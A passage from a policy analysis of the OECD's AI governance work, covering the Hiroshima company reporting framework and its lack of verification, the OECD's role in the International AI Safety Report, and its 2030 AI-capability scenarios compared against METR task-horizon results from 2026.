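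The interviewees had written for different readers: international bodies, national regulators, business customers, the general public and their own colleagues. Many were unsure what some questions meant or how much detail to give. Several still valued the loose wording because it let firms with very different products take part.

In June the researchers met in Tokyo with most of the interviewees, government officials and academics. They presented a set of evaluation criteria and a sample ranking of the reports. Some participants objected strongly because they feared that simple scores would discourage companies from taking part. Ema and colleagues agreed and cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people start to aim at it. They wanted readers to give a company credit for openness when it publishes a report. They also called checking the reports' accuracy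 a fundamental prerequisite, but suggested leaving external audits to another mechanism, which they did not name.

Participants in the OECD's own review added that a ranking could penalise honesty. This worry is reasonable, since a company that admits a gap in its testing could score below one that hides the same gap. But the dishonest company scores higher only because nobody checks its answers. The objection is a good argument against ranking unverified reports, and also an argument for verifying them. An auditor can establish whether a company runs the tests it describes, and can do so without scoring the company.

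Supporters of the framework make three main arguments. The one with the best evidence is that writing a report imposes some internal discipline. Participants told both the OECD and the Tokyo researchers that the work had clarified who was responsible for what and had got technical, legal and executive teams talking to one another. This evidence comes from people who chose to take part, and the benefit can't have been equal for every company, because some had mostly rearranged information that was already public.

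Another argument is that companies can learn from one another's reports. Some of the Tokyo interviewees had read other firms' reports, though they remarked on how widely the level of detail varied. The third argument is that the framework will create a shared vocabulary, but so far this is mostly a hope. Ema and colleagues found that companies used even "safety" and "transparency" in different senses, and proposed a glossary.

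Some companies also see a commercial benefit in reporting, as Salesforce argues in a post on the OECD's website, *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. That benefit depends on customers being able to use the reports to tell a careful supplier from a careless one, and Bogen and colleagues doubt that they can.

The case against the framework is that unverified self-reports cannot hold a company to account, and this is largely right. Publishing a claim gives journalists, researchers and former employees something to contradict, but only if the claim is specific. A statement that a firm "has privacy policies" is nearly impossible to disprove. Auditing it would not help much either, since the auditor would confirm it and readers would learn nothing new. For real accountability, the OECD would need more exact answers and someone to check them. Until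 then, the framework is worth having as a management exercise and a public source of information, but not as a safeguard.

### What version 2.0 took from the criticism

The OECD's revised form of May 2026, version 2.0, meets several of the recommendations in the Brookings study by Bogen and colleagues. It has questions suited to each role, a mix of fixed and open answers, and follow-up questions on matters such as who may decide in high-risk cases. The study was probably not the main source of these features, since participants had asked for role-specific questions and more structured answers in 2025.

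The OECD partly addressed other points. Organisations can now say that they have not yet implemented a given control on agents, which helps to separate practice from intention in that area. They can name the metrics they use but need not give the results. Small firms get a simpler route through the form, but not the separate light version that Bogen and colleagues suggested. Readers can search the published reports by keyword, country and period, but the researchers had wanted filters for company size, type of organisation and topic.

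Bogen and colleagues wanted companies to disclose whether an independent party had audited any part of a report, who did it, when, and what they found. This is the main thing the OECD left out, even though it would have meant little work for the Secretariat, since the companies would have supplied the information. The OECD still states that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit.

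The OECD also did not tie new reports to events such as a serious incident or a jump in a system's capabilities. Bogen and colleagues also wanted to admit organisations from 13 countries, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. These countries' governments support the Hiroshima process, but their companies could not report under version 1. Eligibility in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* still depended on where an organisation is based, and no report from any of the 13 countries has appeared.

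### Has reporting changed what companies do?

There is no public evidence that the framework has changed companies' safety practices. The accounts of better co-ordination concern how companies wrote their reports. No published study names a company that added a test, delayed a product or tightened a safeguard because of the framework.

Bogen and colleagues surveyed organisations that had filed a report and asked whether the process had helped change their internal policies. Respondents could answer "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers published the question but no tally of the replies. Even a large majority for "yes" would have been weak evidence, since the respondents would have been judging their own employers.

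The 16 organisations that have filed in both rounds offer a better opportunity, because researchers can compare each one's 2025 and 2026 reports. But the OECD changed the questionnaire between rounds, so a company that first mentions a practice in 2026 may just be answering a new question. Researchers would need to know when the practice began and why. Bogen and colleagues suggested that companies explain in their reports how their processes have changed over time, whether because of the framework or for other reasons. Explanations that included dates would at least give outsiders something to check.

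## What does the OECD contribute to the International AI Safety Report?

The OECD has a seat on the panel that comments on drafts of the Safety Report, but outsiders can't trace its nominee's comments. OECD staff also supplied four scenarios of AI progress to 2030 for the 2026 edition. These scenarios are public, and readers can already compare them with the models of 2026.

### How the Safety Report is made

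The governments at Bletchley Park wanted a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and the risks it poses. The UK commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair the work. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), an interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second full edition followed in February 2026. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the inspiration. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, but no government has that power over the Safety Report.

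According to the latest edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a team of more than 30 people writes the text, led by Bengio, two lead writers and the heads of the chapters. Outside specialists read early drafts. The team then sends a consolidated draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, senior advisers (most of them academics), companies and civil society organisations. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the company reviewers. The writers consider all the comments and use them "where appropriate". Staff from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, run the secretariat.

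The panel only gives technical feedback and does not endorse any policy. The writers have full discretion over the text, which makes no policy recommendations. Under the UK's procedures, the writers should explain where experts disagree and may note dissenting views. They don't attribute comments to panel members, so readers can't tell how much the OECD's nominee changed the text.

### The OECD's seat on the panel

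The OECD joined the report's expert panel between May 2024 and January 2025. The plan in 2023 was for a panel of nominees from the participating countries, and Bengio's account of the interim version mentions experts from 30 countries, the EU and the UN, but none from the OECD. The OECD had a nominee by the time the first full edition came out. The UK government's notices don't give an exact date or a reason for the change.

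The panel membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, as updated in July 2025, names Audrey Plonk, deputy director of the OECD's Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation, as the OECD's nominee. She held one of 33 seats, 30 of which were for countries. Jerry Sheehan, who heads the directorate, may have held the seat before her, but the list gives no earlier names. The 2026 edition lists only the countries and organisations on the panel, so it doesn't show whether Plonk was still the nominee. That list does not include the United States, which had a nominee in July 2025.

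The UK government also expects panel members to promote the findings "in their own countries". The OECD's nominee could spread them more widely than most panel members, because officials from all the OECD's member countries meet in its committees.

### Where the scenarios came from

The scenarios came from the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures. Its three co-chairs are Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein of the German Federal Chancellery. Russell is also a senior adviser to the Safety Report.

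On 14 November 2024, Bengio and a colleague from Mila presented the draft of the first full edition to this group. According to the OECD's summary (2025), experts discussed the need to keep reports on the science separate from reports on policy responses. Later in the meeting, they agreed that the group was best at scenario work. They favoured scenarios of how AI capabilities may evolve, with rigorous definitions and the best available evidence on whether and when each capability might emerge. The summary doesn't link this choice to Bengio's briefing.

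Fifteen months later, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) set out four such scenarios. The six-person OECD team reviewed the research, interviewed nine experts, extrapolated measured trends to 2030, and used foresight methods such as mapping the forces behind a trend and testing assumptions about it. They used information available up to October 2025 and assigned no probabilities to the scenarios. The AI Futures group reviewed the scenarios, and nine national delegations commented.

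The OECD published the scenarios in a working paper, with a notice not to report it as the official view of the OECD or its member countries. Bengio and colleagues are less careful, calling the scenarios "OECD progress scenarios" and writing that "the OECD has developed" them.

The two projects also share many people. Seven of the nine interviewees were Bengio and six of the Safety Report's senior advisers, including Russell. An eighth worked at the AI Security Institute, which helps to run the Report's secretariat. Both of the Report's lead writers gave input on the paper. Plonk and Sheehan gave it "strategic direction", so the OECD's nominee helped shape material that the panel presumably then received for comment. None of this is improper, and the paper discloses it in its acknowledgements and annex. But the scenarios are not an independent check on the Safety Report, because any uncertainty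 found in both documents comes largely from the same experts.

### Four versions of 2030

Hobbs and colleagues describe each scenario with the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, beta scales that compare AI systems with human abilities in nine areas. The scales run from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. AI researchers, psychologists and other experts developed them, and the OECD published them in mid-2025 with scores for the best systems of late 2024. Every score was a 2 or a 3. In the table below, metacognition means judging one's own reasoning and knowing what one doesn't know, and robotic intelligence means acting independently in a natural environment.

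| Ability | Late 2024 | Progress slows, 2030 | Progress continues, 2030 | Progress accelerates, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
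| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The remaining scenario, "Progress stalls", keeps the late-2024 scores, which the authors treat as the level of 2025. The scores for 2030 are hypothetical. The authors also describe what each future would look like and how it could come about:

- Progress stalls: the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They quickly do tasks that take people hours, but they need detailed prompting and review. Larger training runs stop paying off, or investors pull out. The authors compare this to the speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off at about 500 knots.
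- Progress slows: AI systems are useful assistants for well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. They remember key facts but are still poor at learning new skills after release. The comparison is with antibiotics, where discoveries slowed after the 1960s.
- Progress continues: AI systems do many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month. People set the direction, and the systems work with a good deal of autonomy and learn on the job to some extent. The comparison is with Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips.
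- Progress accelerates: AI systems match or surpass people at most or all cognitive work and can revise their own strategies. AI coding assistants speed up the development of AI itself. Robots improve but still mostly lag behind people. The comparison is with DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster than exponentially.

To make the scenarios more concrete, Hobbs and colleagues estimated the length of task that AI could complete in each. They took the measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and having a model attempt the same ones. METR then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which the model's chance of success falls to 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this figure measures how hard a task is, and that the model is usually several times faster than a person.

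For software, the authors started from OpenAI's GPT-5, at 137 minutes, and a doubling time of seven months. (One passage has 217 minutes, evidently a slip for 2 hours 17 minutes.) Figures for other kinds of task came from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), where the researchers warned that many of these data were less robust. In "Progress stalls", task length doubles once and then stays put. Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last in "Progress slows", the same time in "Progress continues", and 10% less time in "Progress accelerates". These are the results for six of the seven kinds of task, at 50% success in mid-2030:

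| Task | Length in 2025 | Doubling time | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 137 minutes | 7 months | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over 1 month |
| Mathematics problems | 119 minutes | 2.9 months | 3 hours | 17 days | Over 1 month | Over 1 month |
| Computer use | 1.8 minutes | 4 months | 3 minutes | 3 hours | Over 1 month | Over 1 month |
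| Web navigation | 2.5 minutes | 5 months | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days | Over 1 month |
| Simulated robotics | 1.8 minutes | 6 months | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days | Over 1 month |
| Driving without intervention | 93 minutes | 20 months | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day |

The longer entries represent more work than they appear to, because they count days and months by the calendar. A month is 43,830 minutes, including nights and weekends, whereas METR counts hours of actual work. So the "2 days" for software in "Progress slows" is about 48 hours of work, more than a normal working week, and the "24 days" in "Progress continues" is more than 14 working weeks. The Safety Report gives only the phrase "a month", so its readers would probably think of a much shorter task.

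The paper calls the 10% speed-up per doubling in its "Progress accelerates" scenario "relatively arbitrary". According to its calculations, the scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster instead, and could arrive in 2034 if each came 3% faster.

### How the scenarios compare with 2026

The software figure for "Progress stalls" was out of date before the OECD published it. Doubling 137 minutes gives about 4.6 hours, which the OECD rounds down to 4. METR had added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to its results in December 2025, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, put that model at about five hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra put its successor, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the bottom of that range is above the 4-hour level at which software progress stops until 2030 in the scenario.

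By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not give reliable readings above 16 hours. In November, it published results from a new set of much longer tasks in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

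A working week is about 40 hours, nearly nine times the 4.6 hours in "Progress stalls" and not far short of the "Progress slows" figure for mid-2030. It is also well above the faster scenarios. Counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, "Progress continues" would have reached about 10 hours by November 2026 and "Progress accelerates" about 12. The new tasks make the comparison inexact, but the gap is large. One cause is the doubling time. METR's 2025 data gave seven months for the long-run trend and a possible speed-up to four months in 2024, and the OECD used seven.

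Progress could still stall later. Hobbs and colleagues mention a future in which AI advances rapidly until 2027 and then plateaus. But that plateau would be far higher than the one they describe under "Progress stalls", and for software that scenario is no longer possible as originally described.

METR's task lengths exaggerate what models can do in ordinary jobs. Its original tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while real work often depends on context and judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgment from the November update. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research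 group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths inferred from benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the inferred lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

The trend itself also has a statistical problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and finds that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The OECD's software projection starts above this easier range, but earlier models had to pass through it, so some past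 doublings probably required less improvement than they seemed to.

None of this makes the figure for "Progress stalls" correct, since the paper used METR's own measure to set it. It does support another part of the paper's analysis, which predicted the fastest progress on tasks with easily checked answers, such as mathematics and coding. The paper's experts also expected open-ended and highly social tasks to remain difficult. So far, these expectations have matched 2026 better than the four growth rates have.

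### Should the scenarios have had probabilities?

The four scenarios range from no progress to AI that outperforms people at almost all cognitive work. The Safety Report leaves out the paper's eight variants, one of which is superintelligence. Hobbs and colleagues consider every scenario and variant plausible and say the list is not exhaustive, so the scenarios as a set rule out very little about AI in 2030.

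The paper gives the scenarios no probabilities, on the grounds that the uncertainties are too great to estimate them accurately. The experts consulted had little confidence in their own predictions, and the scenarios are meant to inform policy discussions, not to predict. Scenarios without probabilities are enough for some purposes. For example, a government can check whether a planned law would fail in any of the four futures without knowing which is most likely, and assigning each one an unfounded 25% probability would not help.

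But a government also has to decide how much to spend on preparing for each future, and for that it needs at least a rough idea of the odds. These can be given as wide ranges when uncertainty is great. The OECD paper has some of the necessary information, since it reports that the experts' expectations for 2030 matched "Progress slows" and "Progress continues". Bengio and colleagues omit this from their summary of the scenarios, so their readers may assume that all four are equally likely.

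At the AI Futures meeting in November 2024, one expert had suggested handling disagreement by publishing the spread of experts' answers. A spread from nine interviewees would have been crude, but it would have given governments more information than the word "plausible". The Safety Report does use numerical forecasts elsewhere. In the same chapter, it cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey whose median forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030.

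### The UN's scientific panel

The UN now has its own scientific panel, with 40 members from all five UN regions. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. To complement the panel's work, Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 Safety Report to "emerging risks", meaning those from the most capable AI. They dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered.

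The division is incomplete, since the Safety Report still has sections on jobs and human autonomy. Several people also work on both sides. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf among its members, and both are senior advisers to the Safety Report. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy on technology, was on the Safety Report's advisory panel in July 2025.

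The narrower scope suits the OECD's scenarios, which are about how capable AI may become. It leaves less room for much of the OECD's other AI work, including on privacy and the environment.
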